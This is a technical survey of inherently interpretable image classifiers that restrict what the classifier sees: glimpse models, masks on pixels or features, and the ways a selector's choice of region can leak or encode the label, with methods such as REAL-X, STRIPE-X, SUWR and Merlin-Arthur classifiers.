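*Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) introduced the recurrent attention model, which classifies an image from a series of small crops called glimpses. At each step, a recurrent network processes one glimpse, updates its memory and outputs the position of the next. Policy gradients train it to choose useful positions. The approach worked on simple images such as handwritten digits, but it was hard to extend to photographs. A later version for dog breeds gained little from any glimpse after the first. The best models of this family also combined crops at several resolutions. The coarsest crop covered nearly the entire image, so the classifier still received a blurred view of the background.

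Elsayed, Kornblith and Le (2019), in *Saccader*, made glimpses work on ImageNet. Their classifier is a BagNet with a receptive field of 77 pixels. It divides a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 361 overlapping patches, 8 pixels apart, and computes a score $s_c(p)$ for every class $c$ and patch $p$. The selector picks $T$ patches at locations $l_1,\dots,l_T$, with $T=6$ in training, and the network averages their scores:

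$$S_c=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}s_c(p_{l_t})$$

The rest of the picture contributes nothing to this sum, and each chosen patch contributes exactly its own score divided by $T$.

The selector applies a few convolutional layers to the patch features to widen their receptive field, then compares all 361 locations and gives each a probability. To avoid picking the same patch twice, it subtracts 100,000 from the score of each visited location, which makes that location's probability practically zero.

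Policy gradients alone struggle here because a selector that starts with random picks earns few rewards to learn from. Elsayed and colleagues therefore trained the model in three steps:

1. They trained the BagNet to classify photographs from the average over all patches.
2. They ranked the patches by their highest score for any class, and trained the selector to output the first twelve in that order.
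3. They trained everything together, with a reward of 1 if the prediction after six glimpses was correct. They sampled two sequences of glimpses per image and used the average accuracy on the current batch as $b$. An ordinary classification loss continued to train the BagNet.

None of these steps needs object location labels. The second provides a sensible starting point, which the third can improve. That improvement matters because the patches with the highest class scores tend to cluster around the same few features, so simply choosing those patches works less well. At equal coverage of the image, Saccader was more accurate than choosing patches by class score, at random, or by edge strength. It was also more accurate than an earlier glimpse model restricted to crops of the same size.

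On a sample of 3,906 ImageNet photographs, Saccader classified 70.1% correctly. The BagNet scored 72.0% using all the patches, so discarding most of them lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. An ordinary 50-layer ResNet scored 76.7%.

The paper's best-known result, 75.0% accuracy from less than a third of the image, comes from a larger system that combines Saccader with NASNet, a more powerful convolutional network. Saccader chose the locations on the usual small photographs, and Elsayed and colleagues cut the corresponding crops from versions 331 pixels wide. NASNet, which they had fine-tuned on such crops, then made the prediction. Six crops of 113 by 113 pixels would cover 70% of the photograph if they didn't overlap, but these covered only 29.5%, so they must have overlapped heavily. NASNet received only that 29.5%, but Saccader had already processed the whole picture to choose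 the crops.

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether the chosen patches mattered by blacking them out and giving the altered photographs to a separate ResNet-50. Its accuracy fell further than when they blacked out patches chosen by the other methods, so the patches contain evidence that another classifier also relies on. For Saccader's own predictions, the sum above is better evidence than this test.

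Restricting the input did not make Saccader's predictions stable. Changes of at most 2 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, chosen to mislead the network, reduced its accuracy to 0.3%. A map could correctly show the six patches Saccader used in both the original and the altered photograph without explaining why such a small change led to a different label.

### Glimpses without a trained selector

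Dallain, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps*, avoid the problem of training a selector by using DINO, a vision transformer already trained without labels. DINO first processes the whole photograph. They merge the attention maps from its last layer, each a grid of 14 by 14 patches, by taking the highest value at each location. They then reveal a square window, 48 or 80 pixels across, around the location with the highest value, suppress that part of the map and repeat, up to ten times.

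A second run of DINO receives only the revealed patches, and a linear classifier trained on ordinary photographs assigns the label. Dallain and colleagues remove the hidden patches before any information passes between patches, so this is early masking. Accuracy rose much faster than with randomly placed windows, even though those revealed more of the picture. The classifier recovered most of the original accuracy with less than half of the pixels, but needed nearly the whole image to match it.

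The same windows also helped a different classifier. A ResNet-50 that received a single 48-pixel crop was more accurate when DINO chose the location than when the crop came from the centre of the image, a random location, or a location chosen by either of two saliency models. One of these, UNISAL, predicts human gaze better than DINO does, so the regions that people look at are not always the most useful to a classifier.

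The predicted label can change as the classifier receives more of the image. Dallain and colleagues report that more images were labelled correctly at least once during the ten steps than when the classifier received the full image. This comparison favors the partial views, because an image counts as correct if any of the ten predictions is right. Many of the images labelled correctly only from partial views were correct at just a few steps. A map of the windows therefore applies only to the prediction at one step, and adding another window can change that prediction.

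### Masks on the feature grid

Square windows fit most objects poorly. A learned mask can follow an object's shape and vary in size, but many such masks act on deep features instead of pixels.

Bounded logit attention, the method that Baumhauer and colleagues propose, selects locations on the 7 by 7 feature grid of EfficientNet-B0, a compact convolutional network whose weights they keep frozen. The selector computes a score for each feature vector $f_i$ with a learned vector $u$, cuts off positive values and applies a softmax:

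$$\ell_i=\min(u\cdot f_i,\,0),\qquad q_i=\frac{\exp(\theta\ell_i)}{\sum_j\exp(\theta\ell_j)}$$

All locations with a score of zero or more share the highest weight. During training, the classifier receives the weighted sum of the vectors. After training, the mask keeps only the locations with $\ell_i=0$, and the classifier receives the average of their vectors.

With the paper's setting of $\theta=0.1$, four locations with scores of 3, 0.5, −10 and −40 get weights of 0.42, 0.42, 0.15 and 0.01 during training, and final weights of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. The hard mask is close enough to the soft one for the classifier to keep working, and the number of selected locations can vary between images. A variant also drops locations with below-average weight during training, so the training and final masks differ less.

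Selection reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. With this variant, the network classified 99.05% of cat and dog photographs correctly, compared with 99.12% without selection. For 120 dog breeds, accuracy was 82.7% with selection and 83.6% without, and for 200 bird species there was no significant difference. Training only the selector and leaving the finished classifier unchanged gave about the same accuracy on average.

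Baumhauer and colleagues also tried adding the global vector of Jetley and colleagues to each feature vector before scoring. In an ordinary softmax that term cancels, but here it does not, because the scores are first cut off at zero. The network learned to push the scores down to around −1,000, where the cut-off has no effect, and then selected a single location. They abandoned the idea, but the result shows how easily a network can learn to get around a constraint that only shapes the scores.

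The paper describes its explanations as faithful by construction. This is true of the grid, since vectors outside the mask don't enter the average, but not of the photograph, because EfficientNet-B0's Squeeze-and-Excitation modules let every vector depend on the whole picture. The paper checks the link to the photograph with LIME, a post-hoc method that blacks out random combinations of squares and estimates how much each square matters to the prediction. The rank correlation between LIME's scores and the paper's soft maps was between 0.37 and 0.47 on the three datasets. For Grad-CAM, the correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47.

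These correlations are modest, but leakage may not be the only reason. LIME makes its own errors, and its scores came from the original classifier without the selector. Baumhauer and colleagues didn't test unfamiliar backgrounds. In their user study, 62 volunteers judged the masks more reasonable than Grad-CAM maps 71% of the time and less reasonable 14% of the time, but this measures only how plausible the masks seemed.

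### Several masks in one network

Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *AIM*, place masks at several depths of a convolutional network, such as ConvNeXt-tiny or ResNet-50. If $S_k(x)$ is the feature grid after stage $k$, a small network $M_k$ estimates a map from it, Gumbel-Softmax $G$ turns the map into ones and zeros, and the mask multiplies a processed copy of the features:

$$O_k=T_k(S_k(x))\odot G\big(M_k(S_k(x))\big)$$

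$T_k$ consists of a few extra layers. The network enlarges the coarser masked grids, adds them to the finer ones and classifies from the sum. During training, each stage also has its own classifier, so every mask has to keep enough evidence to predict the label. An optional penalty pushes the share of open locations towards a target. The target starts at 100% and falls gradually to 25% or 35%, which gives the network time to adapt.

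Alshami and colleagues tested the method on two bird datasets with misleading backgrounds. Waterbirds consists of birds pasted onto pictures of water or land, with 95% or 100% of the training birds on the expected background. The usual score is accuracy on the hardest group of test images, such as waterbirds on land. In TravelingBirds, the background predicts the species in training but not in testing. The table gives results for ConvNeXt-tiny in percent. Localisation is the share of a Grad-CAM heatmap that falls on the bird.

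| Masks, target area | Waterbirds 100%: accuracy | Waterbirds 100%: localisation | Waterbirds 95%: accuracy | Waterbirds 95%: localisation | TravelingBirds: accuracy | TravelingBirds: localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 68.3 | 59.5 | 74.4 |
| Two stages, 25% | 74.0 | 58.0 | 92.7 | 75.0 | 77.4 | 85.0 |
| Two stages, 35% | 78.1 | 68.5 | 92.3 | 71.7 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
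| Three stages, 25% | 73.6 | 60.1 | 91.2 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 79.0 |
| Three stages, 35% | 77.1 | 57.2 | 90.7 | 63.0 | 71.5 | 72.6 |

Every version was far more accurate than the plain network, but localisation did not always improve with accuracy. With masks at three stages and a target of 35%, accuracy on the hardest group nearly doubled on Waterbirds 100% while localisation stayed at 57.2. On the other two tests, accuracy rose by 9 and 12 points and localisation fell. The localisation score is computed from a post-hoc heatmap of the masked network, so it doesn't directly show whether the masks fit the birds. On ordinary photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy rose by about one point.

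Background can still affect the predictions of Alshami and colleagues' model because its backbone runs unmasked, although they say of their masks that "what you see causes what you get". With filters 7 positions wide, ConvNeXt-tiny's last two stages have theoretical receptive fields of 1,096 and 1,688 pixels, several times the width of a typical input. Influence concentrates near the centre of such fields, but nothing keeps the background out of the vectors on the bird. The two-stage versions mask only the grids from these two stages, and because the network adds the grids together, a location that one mask drops can return through the other.

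Alshami and colleagues first tried applying the masks inside the backbone, which would limit this mixing because later layers would receive only what earlier masks had kept. On ordinary bird photographs, accuracy was 84.0% with two masked stages and 72.8% with three, compared with about 89% for the final design, and the masks tended to stay fully open despite the area penalty. The final design trained better but gives a weaker guarantee against mixing.

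### Removing patches before a second network

Aniraj and colleagues' iFAM model, from a 2025 paper that first appeared as *Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, solves the leakage problem with two complete vision transformers. The first processes the whole image and divides it into background and a chosen number of parts. It learns from class labels and from losses that encourage parts to be coherent and to correspond across images. The model merges the parts into one binary mask, and the second network classifies the image using only the patches inside it. Gumbel-Softmax and the straight-through estimator carry the second network's gradients back to the first.

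The second network enforces the mask by changing its self-attention. With $Q$, $K$ and $V$ for the matrices that a transformer computes from its patch vectors of length $D$, each layer becomes

$$\text{softmax}\Big(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt D}+B\Big)V,\qquad B_{ij}=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if patch } i \text{ or } j \text{ is masked}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An ordinary softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, but $\exp(-\infty)$ is zero, so masked patches can't send information to the others in any layer. Inside the mask, the patches mix freely. The guarantee therefore covers the selected region as a whole, and the features at the beak can still describe the legs. (The 2026 model from the study of metonymy goes further by processing each part in isolation.)

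The next table shows what each component contributes, in percent. The first two columns give accuracy on 200 bird species with ordinary backgrounds and with pasted ones. The MetaShift column gives accuracy on the hardest group in a test of telling cats from dogs, in which the training dogs mostly appear outdoors and the test dogs indoors.

| Model | Birds, ordinary | Birds, pasted | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
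| Full model | 90.1 | 86.1 | 88.6 |
| Soft masks between the networks | 90.6 | 85.7 | 86.3 |
| One region, without the losses that shape parts | 90.3 | 80.2 | 79.1 |
| First network alone (late mask) | 89.1 | 76.0 | 75.5 |

Most of the gain comes from moving the mask from the deep features to the input. Replacing strict removal with a soft mask lowered scores by only 0.4 and 2.3 points, although Aniraj and colleagues conclude from this result that strict removal is necessary. The part-shaping losses mattered much more. Without them, the mask is just as strict, but the selector may include misleading background.

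Results on other datasets were similar. One test compares accuracy on photographs with backgrounds from the right class and photographs with backgrounds from a random class. The difference was 2.4 points for iFAM and 6.0 for an ordinary DINOv2 model. In chest X-rays, where a drainage tube often accompanies a collapsed lung, the full model had an AUROC of 65.9% on the hardest group. The first network alone had 48.1%, slightly worse than guessing.

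Early masking also lets a person edit the evidence. With eight parts on MetaShift, one part consistently covered indoor furnishings, presumably because most training cats were indoors. Deleting it from every mask raised accuracy on the hardest group from 78.8% to 81.7%. The same kind of edit to the first network alone helped less, raising accuracy from 75.5% to 76.8%. On the X-rays, it had no effect on the hardest group, whereas iFAM improved from 65.9% to 67.3%. One would expect these differences if late masks leave copies of the deleted evidence elsewhere. However, the edit lowered iFAM's average AUROC on the X-rays from 92.1% to 90.6%.

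The masks are only moderately precise. On pasted backgrounds, the overlap between the mask and the bird's true outline was 63.7% of the total area they covered with four parts, and 70.2% with sixteen. Aniraj and colleagues found that the first network often mistook background objects for parts of a bird. Those objects then reached the classifier and were visible on the map.

### Replacing pixels with noise

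A transformer can skip a patch, but a convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so designers have to fill the removed regions with something. Black areas make the picture unlike anything in ordinary training data. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, use noise instead. A UNet, a convolutional network that outputs a grid as large as its input, produces a mask $m$ with values between 0 and 1, and a ResNet-18 classifies the mixture

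$$x'=m\odot x+(1-m)\odot N,\qquad N=\text{mean}(x)+\text{SD}(x)\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise and SD is the standard deviation. Because the mask is continuous, ordinary gradients can train it. One loss term pushes the mask values towards a distribution with most of its weight near 0 and 1, and another penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. The same ResNet also classifies the unmasked picture, and a further term keeps its features for the two versions similar.

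Without the term that controls the mask's values, the selector kept nearly the whole image. In a sample of 500 ImageNet images, the masks averaged about 0.5, so the network kept considerably more than the target distribution's average of 0.29.

The mask reduced accuracy on ImageNet from 70.2% for an ordinary ResNet-18 to 68.0%. Accuracy fell further on the small images of CIFAR-100, from 75.5% to 67.0%, but by only 0.6 to 2.1 points on three sets of medical scans. When Formby and colleagues placed ImageNet objects on random scenes, the network with the mask classified 60.0% of the pictures correctly, compared with 57.2% for the ordinary network. Both scored about 2% on ImageNet-A, a collection of unusually difficult photographs. The researchers compared the masks with other heatmaps by eye and did not measure overlap with the objects. On ultrasound scans, removing the black border was enough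 to satisfy the area constraint, so the masks often kept most of the scan itself.

The mask excludes information only approximately, although the paper presents it as a direct guarantee about what information the classifier receives. Suppose a patch of sea measures 100 by 100 pixels and has a mask value of 0.1 throughout, so that the noise is nine times as strong as the picture. A convolutional network can still easily recover the sea's colour by averaging over the patch, because averaging 10,000 independent noise values shrinks the noise by a factor of 100. If the sea differs from the average colour of the photograph by one standard deviation, it shifts the patch's average by 0.1 standard deviations, while the remaining noise is only about 0.009.

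Even where the mask is exactly zero, the classifier receives some information about the removed parts. The noise takes its mean and spread from the complete photograph, so it reveals the picture's overall brightness and variation. It is unknown how much the trained network uses this information or what gets through where the mask is between zero and one. Noise with fixed statistics would prevent the first leak, and a binary mask would prevent the second.

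The second, unmasked prediction is more accurate than the first on most of the datasets, so a user may prefer it, but it is made without the mask. Formby and colleagues suggest treating disagreement between the two predictions as a sign that evidence outside the mask mattered.

### What the selector can still pass on

Nearly all these selectors process the whole image, so the background can influence the label through the choice of region even if none of its pixels reach the classifier. For example, a selector might use the sea to find a bird, and choose the wrong region when the background is strange. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that Saccader's patch selection remains hard to interpret for this reason. The background's influence on region choice may also contribute to iFAM's remaining four-point loss on pasted backgrounds.

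The outline of a mask can also reveal the class. If a mask removes an albatross and keeps the sea around it, the classifier could recognise the bird from the silhouette of the hole, but a viewer who sees only water in the kept pixels would conclude that the model used the habitat. Noise in the hole makes its border visible to a convolutional network, and a transformer can infer the border from the positions of the remaining patches. Saccader is less exposed to this problem because it averages the scores of its patches without using their positions. Its choice of patches can still depend on the class, as can the choice of region in the other designs.

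In the table, exclusion and locality refer to what the final classifier receives, leaving aside any influence through the choice of region.

| Design | Classifier | Where selection acts | Exclusion | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saccader | BagNet or NASNet | Patches of the photograph | Yes | Yes, for each patch |
| Dallain and colleagues | DINO, a vision transformer | Patches, before the second run | Yes | Only for the revealed area as a whole |
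| Baumhauer and colleagues | EfficientNet-B0 | Deep feature grid | For feature vectors, not pixels | No |
| Alshami and colleagues | ConvNeXt or ResNet | Several feature grids | For feature vectors, not pixels | No |
| iFAM | Vision transformer | Patches, in every layer of the second network | Yes | Only for the selected area as a whole |
| Formby and colleagues | ResNet-18 | Pixels | Approximately | Approximately, for the kept area as a whole |

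## When the choice of region gives away the answer

Suppose every photograph in a set of cat and dog pictures has a patch of bare wall on the left and another on the right. A selector sees the whole photograph and keeps the left patch if the animal is a cat and the right patch if it is a dog. A predictor trained alongside it answers "cat" when it receives the left patch and "dog" when it receives the right one, so it is always correct. The predictor receives no other pixels, and the features of the kept patch describe that patch accurately, so exclusion and locality both hold. But the map marks bare wall that looks the same in both classes.

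This is label encoding, the failure that the premise of neutral selection is meant to rule out.

### How much a choice can carry

A mask can hide nearly all of an image's pixels, and the choice of which patches to keep can still encode the class. A choice among $n$ possible masks can carry up to $\log_2 n$ bits. Choosing one of the 196 patches in a 14 by 14 grid can therefore carry 7.6 bits, which is enough to distinguish 196 classes and almost enough for 200 bird species. Choosing two patches allows 19,110 combinations, or 14.2 bits, which is more than the 10 bits needed for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Choosing ten allows about 54 bits.

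Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that joint training rewards this use of the mask. The selector picks a mask $s$, the predictor $q$ receives the kept pixels, and both learn to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y\mid x\odot s)-\lambda\,|s|\big]$$

where $|s|$ is the number of kept pixels and $\lambda$ the price of each. Suppose the image determines the class and there are no more classes than pixels. The best solution then keeps at most one pixel per image. The proof assigns each class its own pixel. The selector does the classifying and keeps the pixel for the class it has found, and the predictor only has to learn which pixel stands for which class. Its predictions are perfect, and any solution that keeps more pixels pays a higher price. A mask that honestly traces a digit with 100 pixels loses to the code by $99\lambda$. If the label is uncertain,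 different masks can stand for different probabilities, so the code can convey doubt as well.

The result describes the optimum for sufficiently flexible networks. Gradient training may not find that optimum, so Jethani and colleagues tested what it does find.

### A predictor that never learned the code

Accuracy can't show whether a model uses encoding, because the code makes the model accurate. Training a new predictor on the masked images isn't a reliable test either. *Don't be fooled* (2023) points out that the new predictor can also learn the code, and the selector then scores highly.

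EVAL-X, a test that Jethani and colleagues propose, instead trains an evaluator on random masks, where each pixel or patch stays visible with probability one half regardless of what the image shows. The left piece of wall is then visible in as many cat pictures as dog pictures, so an evaluator that receives only that patch should give each animal a probability of 50%. After training, the evaluator receives the regions that the selector chose. If the model's own predictor is accurate and the evaluator isn't, the selector's choice of region may have encoded the answer.

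They compared four methods on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. L2X keeps a fixed number of pixels, while INVASE penalises each pixel it keeps. BASE-X is a control that trains the selector and predictor together, as L2X and INVASE do. REAL-X, the method they propose to fix the problem, trains the predictor on random masks, as EVAL-X does, and trains the selector to choose pixels from which this predictor can recognise the digit. For each method, they used the setting that kept the fewest pixels while staying within five percentage points of the 97.8% accuracy on complete images.

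| Method | Predictor learns from | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the EVAL-X evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | the selector's masks | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | the selector's masks | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | the selector's masks | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | random masks | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X kept a single pixel per image, and the evaluator's accuracy on those pixels was barely above the 10% expected from guessing. BASE-X indicated some digits, such as 1 and 7, by keeping a few pixels or none.

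The same thing seems to happen in convolutional networks with medical images. Jethani and colleagues trained the methods on 5,000 chest X-rays to recognise an enlarged heart, with a UNet as the selector and a DenseNet as the predictor. All the methods were at least 73% accurate on 300 test images, compared with 78% for a network that saw complete X-rays. When the evaluator classified the images from the chosen regions, accuracy for the three jointly trained methods fell to between 51.7% and 54.0%, which is indistinguishable from guessing on such a small test set. The evaluator's accuracy was higher with the regions chosen by REAL-X.

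Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the visible regions gave enough information for the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57. REAL-X marked the margins of the heart, which doctors use to judge its size. The rankings show that REAL-X's regions, unlike a blank patch, contain evidence a person can use, but they don't show that the network used the same evidence.

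### What the remedy costs

REAL-X works because it trains the predictor on randomly chosen regions, so the predictor can't learn to associate the selector's choices with particular classes. If the selector keeps a patch of bare wall to signal a class, the prediction doesn't improve, because that patch was visible in a random half of all training pictures, regardless of class.

The drawback of REAL-X is that its predictor has to handle every possible subset of the inputs, including many that a good selector would never choose. On the digits, REAL-X was four percentage points less accurate than a network with the full image. In three synthetic tasks with eleven inputs, between 3% and 11% of the inputs it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1% to 3% for INVASE and BASE-X.

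Training on random halves also prepares the evaluator poorly for masks that keep few patches. On a grid of 196 patches, random halves keep 98 on average, with a standard deviation of 7, so a mask that keeps only 20 practically never occurs in training. The proof that the evaluator learns the right probabilities for every subset assumes ideal training. Jethani and colleagues checked this on the synthetic tasks by training 2,048 separate models, one for each subset, and the evaluator's AUROC was never more than 0.027 below that of the matching model. The check covered vastly fewer subsets than an image has.

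This weakness probably accounts for some of the drops in accuracy in the table. Jethani and colleagues observe that INVASE kept much the same pixels for every digit. A mask that hardly varies can't encode much about the digit, yet accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3%. For L2X, the conclusion holds however good the evaluator is, because no predictor could identify a digit from the value of one background pixel.

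### Codes made of content

A selector can also exploit a predictor that learned from random masks. Suppose a patch of sea alone makes "albatross" 55% likely, a patch of grass alone makes "sparrow" 55% likely, and nearly every photograph contains some of each. A selector that recognises the bird can keep sea for every albatross and grass for every sparrow. The predictor then predicts the right bird every time, though the kept patch justifies only slightly more confidence than a coin toss. Even the evaluator's accuracy would be 100%. The problem would show only in the evaluator's probabilities, which never exceed 55% for the right answer.

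Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, offer a definition that covers this case as well as the bare wall. Let $v$ be the set of kept patches and $a$ their content. A selection is free of encoding if

$$p(y\mid x_v=a)=p(y\mid x_v=a,\ \text{the selector chose } v)$$

for practically every selection that occurs. Knowing that the selector chose these patches must not change the probabilities of the classes once their content is known. For the wall, the left side of the equation is 50% and the right side 100%. For the sea, they are 55% and 100%.

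Jethani and colleagues distinguish three kinds of encoding. In position-based encoding, the location of the patch gives the class, as with the wall. In prediction-based encoding, the selector predicts an answer and keeps whatever content suggests it, as with the sea and the grass. In marginal encoding, one part of the input determines which other part matters. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal, an image of the heart helps to predict whether a patient with chest pain will die, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explanation that shows only the relevant image leaves out the troponin result that made it relevant.

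Puli and colleagues built a visual version from small photographs divided into four patches. The colour of the top left patch determined whether the label came from the animal at the top right or the one at the bottom right. A complete explanation therefore needs two patches, the colour and the animal that determines the label. If colours and animals are independent and equally common, seeing only a dog at the top right makes the label "dog" 75% likely. Also knowing that the selector chose that patch makes the label certain, because the choice reveals the colour.

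They allowed REAL-X to keep one patch, and in every image of the dataset it kept the animal that the colour pointed to, which is marginal encoding. In the synthetic tasks of Jethani and colleagues, however, REAL-X could keep as many inputs as it needed, and it always included the one that determined which others mattered. The jointly trained methods included that input only 24% to 62% of the time. REAL-X thus prevents a predictor from learning a private code, but its choice of regions can still encode the label if the area limit is too small to fit both the determining input and the inputs it points to.

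EVAL-X has the same weakness. Puli and colleagues prove that only selections without encoding can get the best possible score, but that an encoding selection can beat a non-encoding one when there is a tight limit on how much of the input is kept. Their alternative, STRIPE-X, takes the EVAL-X score and subtracts 20 times the information that the choice gives about the label beyond the kept content. In the table, higher scores are better, and a selection that gives no information about the label scores −0.69 on EVAL-X.

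| What the selector keeps | Encodes the label? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal it points to | No | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom right patch | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| A patch whose position stands for the class | Yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best suggests the chosen answer | Yes | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| Only the animal that the colour points to | Yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |

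EVAL-X ranks two of the three encoding selections above always keeping the same patch, which is uninformative but doesn't give away the answer. STRIPE-X ranks all three below it. However, STRIPE-X needs another model to estimate how predictable the selector's choice is, and Puli and colleagues warn that errors in these estimates can lead to a wrong result. Four patches are also far easier to handle than 196.

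### Choosing without seeing the rest

A designer can prevent encoding by withholding the information that makes it possible, instead of testing for it afterwards. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) defines label leakage by the same comparison as Puli and colleagues. It also defines feature leakage, in which the choice of region reveals something about the content of the hidden regions.

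Their smallest example has two switches, and the label is the number that are on. The selector shows the first switch if both are on, the second if exactly one is on, and neither if both are off. The predictor can always infer the label from which switch is shown, if any, even though it sees only three of the eight switch positions across the four possible cases. Without leakage, it would need to see both switches every time.

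Oosterhuis and colleagues proved that a selector is free of both kinds of leakage exactly when the probability of each selection depends only on the content it selects. They used this condition to test existing methods on a task with ten binary inputs, for which they could calculate the lowest error any leak-free selector can achieve. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and another method, TabNet, all had lower errors, so they all leaked. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two inputs, although the label depends on all ten.

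Their own method, sequential unmasking without reversion (SUWR), meets the condition by revealing the image in steps. The selector starts with the whole image hidden and picks a first patch to reveal. At each later step it uses only the revealed patches to either stop or pick another, and it never hides a patch again. So a patch that stays hidden can't have influenced any of the choices.

The first choice therefore has the same probabilities for every picture. This is unavoidable if the selector may keep only one patch and any combination of patch contents can occur. The probability of keeping a patch may then depend only on that patch's content, and the probabilities must add up to one. If changing one patch made it more likely to be selected, some other patch would have to become less likely to be selected even though its content hadn't changed. So the probabilities can't depend on content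 at all.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, SUWR was more accurate with six patches of 3 by 3 pixels than a method that always shows the same ten patches. It recognised one bag from three patches along its edges and an empty patch above it. The selector had not seen the hidden pixels, so the lack of fabric in the empty patch was itself evidence for the prediction. In the cats and dogs example, an equally empty patch was a code for the answer, and a reader can't distinguish the two cases from the maps alone.

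The recurrent attention model chooses each glimpse based on earlier ones. It resembles SUWR as long as its first glimpse doesn't depend on the picture and no coarse crop shows the whole scene. Both have the practical drawback that the selector has to run again at every step. SUWR's image tests used pictures of 28 by 28 pixels.

The condition is also stricter than neutral selection requires. A selector that finds the bird and keeps it will violate the condition, because keeping one patch reveals that the bird is not in another. This gives information about the hidden pixels, but it may add nothing about the species beyond what the kept patch shows. Oosterhuis and colleagues argue that feature leakage leads to label leakage wherever features and labels are correlated. They usually are correlated in photographs, though the extra information about the label could be slight.

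### Scoring every patch on its own

A milder restriction lets the selector process every patch, but only one at a time. *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) studies this arrangement in a task it calls selective dependence classification. Each input is a mosaic of $m$ segments. One foreground segment determines the label, and the others are background, drawn independently of the label. A focus network $f$ scores each segment separately, and a classifier receives the softmax-weighted average of the segments.

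Because the right segment is known, they can define interpretability as the share of mosaics in which the foreground segment has the highest score. They call this share FT, for "focus true". High accuracy didn't guarantee a high FT, and they constructed three tasks to show why.

In the first task, the focus network gave low scores to the foreground segments of one of the three classes. The average for that class was therefore mostly background, and the classifier learned to treat background as the sign of that class. Pandey and colleagues compare this to a map that explains the label "dog" by a patch of blue sky. A network that focused correctly was possible, but training didn't find it. In the second task, a linear focus network couldn't separate foreground from background, and the classifier compensated for the focus network's mistakes. In the third, the classifier was powerful enough to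 recognise the class from the plain average of all segments before the focus network had learned anything useful. All three models reached 100% accuracy with an FT of about 70%.

These tasks were designed to produce the problem, so they don't show how common it is. A more natural test used mosaics of nine small photographs from CIFAR-10. Only one photograph in each mosaic showed a car, plane or bird, and the label depended on that photograph. The table shows averages over three training runs, in percent. Sparsemax can give a segment a weight of exactly zero, spherical softmax makes the weights proportional to the squared scores, and the entropy penalty discourages the network from spreading weight across segments.

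| Attention | Averaging the photographs: accuracy | FT | Averaging deeper features: accuracy | FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0 | 79.8 | 95.1 | 86.2 |
| Softmax with entropy penalty | 94.8 | 80.0 | 95.4 | 83.6 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8 | 91.4 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2 | 91.1 | 95.1 | 91.3 |
| Hard attention | 92.1 | 87.6 | 74.5 | 86.5 |

With ordinary softmax attention on the photographs, the attention map highlighted an irrelevant picture in one mosaic out of five, but the predicted label was wrong in only one out of twenty. Part of this gap may come from the classifier using evidence in segments with low attention weights, rather than from the choice of region encoding the label.

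For hard attention, the set-up limits how much the selector can encode. Whenever the foreground segment loses, the classifier receives the highest-scoring background segment, and the background is the same mixture for every class. With $k$ equally common classes, it follows that

$$\text{accuracy}\le \text{FT}+\frac1k$$

A selector of this kind can convey only one class by omission, as in "neither of the other two". With three classes, perfect accuracy therefore requires an FT of at least 67%. Pandey and colleagues report that hard attention reached 97.3% accuracy with an FT of 12.1% on a synthetic task with three classes, but that FT would allow an accuracy of at most 45%. The two figures can't both be right if the test followed the procedure they describe, so this result is poor evidence of encoding.

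The limit doesn't apply to most convolutional selectors. Their receptive fields let the score at each location depend on the rest of the picture, and in real photographs the background varies with the class.

### An opponent that exploits the code

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) leaves the selector's view unrestricted and adds an adversary. The names Merlin and Arthur come from a type of interactive proof in complexity theory. Merlin selects a region to help the classifier, Arthur, find the correct class. A second selector, Morgana, picks a region to lead Arthur to the wrong one. Arthur doesn't know which of them chose the region and may answer "don't know".

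In their example, every photograph of a boat or an island contains both sea and sky. Merlin and Arthur could agree that sea means "boat" and sky means "island". But Morgana can then show Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat, and he will answer "island". To avoid these errors, Arthur has to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin can succeed only with a region that Morgana can't find in the other class, such as the hull. The code with the two pieces of wall would fail in the same way, since every cat picture also contains the right-hand patch.

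Two measurable error rates give a guarantee. Let $\epsilon_c$ be the rate at which Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's regions, and $\epsilon_s$ the rate at which Morgana deceives him, each for the worse of the two classes. Precision is the average probability that another image containing the selected region belongs to the same class. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

$$\text{precision}\;\ge\;1-\epsilon_c-\frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s/\alpha}{1-\epsilon_c+\kappa\,\epsilon_s/(\alpha B)}$$

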